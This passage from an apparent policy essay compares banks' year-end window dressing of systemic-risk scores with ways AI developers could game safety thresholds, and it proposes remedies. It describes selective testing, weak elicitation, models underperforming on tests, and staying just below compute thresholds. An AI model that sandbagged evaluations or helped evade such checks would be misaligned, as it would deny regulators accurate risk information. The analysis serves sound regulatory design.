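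European banks show a similar pattern. Investment Executive reported that BIS researchers found a "large and systematic contraction" in the scores of EU G-SIBs at year-end. A few banks seemed to have avoided designation in some years. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found larger reductions at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Committee's research attributes about half of the year-end contractions to window dressing.

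Banks' trade groups dispute this. GFMA, IIF and ISDA told the Committee in 2024 that its proposal did not rest on robust evidence, and the Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* also questions the research. These groups have an interest in the outcome, but they are right that a December dip alone proves little. The stronger evidence is that the dip is largest where banks gain most from it.

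A bank that games its score also harms others, because the international score is relative. If rivals' cuts shrink every sample total by 2%, a bank that changes nothing goes from 228 to 233 and moves up a band. SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* points out that this gives the honest bank a stronger reason to do the same. The ECB (2023) adds that the distortion can affect competition between banks. An AI threshold that compares a new model with rivals' models would have a similar weakness, since one developer's test results would depend partly on what the others released.

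### Averages and narrower bands

The main reform is to replace year-end figures with averages over the year. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 13.4% for the last 10 of 250 working days, its year-end figure falls by 13.4% but its daily average falls by only 0.5%. To lower the average by 13.4%, it would have to hold 13.4% fewer derivatives all year.

In 2024 the Basel Committee favoured daily averages but also asked for views on monthly and quarterly ones. If the averages used month-end figures, a bank could still get the full reduction by shrinking briefly at the end of each month. The Committee also warned that averaging only some indicators daily could shift window dressing to the others. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October.

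In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed daily averages for four indicators that banks can adjust easily, including derivatives, and monthly averages for five others. It judged that daily figures for items such as hard-to-value assets would cost more than they were worth. That seems reasonable, because banks would struggle to sell such assets quickly.

The Federal Reserve would also divide the second score's 100-point bands into 20-point bands worth 0.1 percentage points each. If a bank's score went from 229 to 230, its surcharge would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%, instead of from 1.0% to 1.5%. For the bank with $1.5 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the increase would shrink from $7.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Narrower bands should reduce bunching below the lines, but every bank would be close to a line. The average reward for lowering the score by a point would stay the same, so narrower bands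 work best with averaging.

The proposal would also loosen the rule by dividing most of the second score's multipliers by 1.2. The Federal Reserve argues that economic growth has raised scores without making banks riskier. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rule at the start of December. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that six American banks faced higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method, and that the reforms could narrow the gap.

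### What AI developers have done and what they could do

AI developers have the same opportunities as banks and more control over the measurement, since they often choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. But most evidence of selective testing is about making models look better, not safer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A company that can test many variants and publish only the best result gets a flattering score even if the variants are equally good. The same method would work on a danger test if the company published only the least dangerous result, but this case does not show that anyone has done so.

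Some documented conduct on safety tests has had the same effect as gaming the rules. Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, and it has reworded thresholds as its models approached them. OpenAI added a second condition to its rule for internal safeguards when a model first met the original condition. None of this proves that either company meant to avoid a duty. Both have also imposed stricter safeguards when they could have argued for weaker ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

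Weak elicitation would be the easiest form of gaming to hide. AISI found in its cyber tests that a small token budget can hide much of a model's ability, so a developer that wanted a reassuring result could keep last year's budget and justify it as consistent with earlier tests. Outsiders should still be slow to assume bad faith, because honest testers also under-elicit. Irregular did so with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it had no obligation of its own to escape through a low score. Models can also underperform on tests, which would lower a developer's scores even if it did everything properly.

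A developer could also exploit timing by testing an early version of a model and releasing a later one under an exemption for minor changes. California's heavier duties depend on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company near $500 million in revenue could delay some December sales until January and put off those duties for a year.

A developer could also stop a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's compute threshold. Bunching below the threshold would be hard to detect because few AI models are near it. If 12 models fell within about 25% of the threshold, at least 10 would have to be below it before chance became an unlikely explanation (a probability of 1.9%). Banking researchers have more data because they can observe the same banks every quarter.

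A developer could also stay below the compute threshold by splitting a model. Two specialised models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, but neither would cross the threshold, and software could pass work between them. Renaming a model is less useful in California, because the law counts later fine-tuning towards the model's total. It could help more under a company framework that requires new tests only for a "new" or materially changed model. Nobody has shown that a developer has used either method to escape a safety duty.

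### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to treat a missing result as a bad one. If Osprey's missing trial counted as an alarm, dropping it would no longer help the developer avoid an any-one trigger, and the developer would again need more than its seven weeks. In an all-of trigger the missing condition would count as met, and in a weighted score the test would count as 100. This would raise a false alarm whenever a test broke down for innocent reasons. A regulator could limit the problem by lifting the duty once the developer completes the test.

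A fine is a weaker deterrent to skipping a test than automatic escalation. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a delayed release could easily cost more. Automatic escalation removes the benefit of skipping the test, so nobody has to guess how large a fine would be enough.

Fixing the tests in advance prevents a developer from choosing them after seeing the results. But Anthropic gave up tests chosen in advance partly because they might miss new dangers, and a fixed test eventually saturates. One compromise is to let developers add tests but not remove them. This works for an any-one trigger, where a new test can only add another way to escalate obligations. It backfires under an all-of trigger, where each new test is another condition that must be met before obligations escalate. In a weighted score, new tests reduce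 the influence of the old ones unless the regulator also fixes the weights.

Outside testers reduce the developer's control over the measurement, which matters because the developer benefits from a low score. They help less if the developer chooses them, pays them and can veto what they publish, since they then face the same pressure as a rating agency. They may also have less time and access than the developer's own staff, and so find less of what the model can do. Escalating when either the developer or the outside tester raises an alarm is therefore safer than replacing the developer's result with the outsider's.

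Averaging over time suits AI capability scores much less well than bank derivatives. A bank's derivatives go up and down, so a yearly average describes its risk better than a single day's figure, but a developer's models mostly become more capable. If their scores rise steadily from 30 to 60 over a year, the average is 45, which badly understates the latest model's capability. The highest valid result is a better guide. Averaging works better for revenue, because moving sales from December to January would lower a three-year average by only a third as much as a single year's figure, although a company very close to the threshold could still gain from it.

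Undisclosed tests make it harder to train or prompt a model for a particular result. US bank regulators, however, are making their stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis, less secretive. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 in September to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said it aimed to improve transparency and public accountability and make capital requirements less volatile. Knowing the test helps banks plan, but also lets them arrange their business to suit it.

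AI regulators could keep some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the abilities they test, the thresholds and the rule for combining results, while keeping the test questions secret. Independent experts would have to check the questions in private, because the public could not judge whether a secret test was good. Regulators would also need to replace the questions regularly, since a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to record them.
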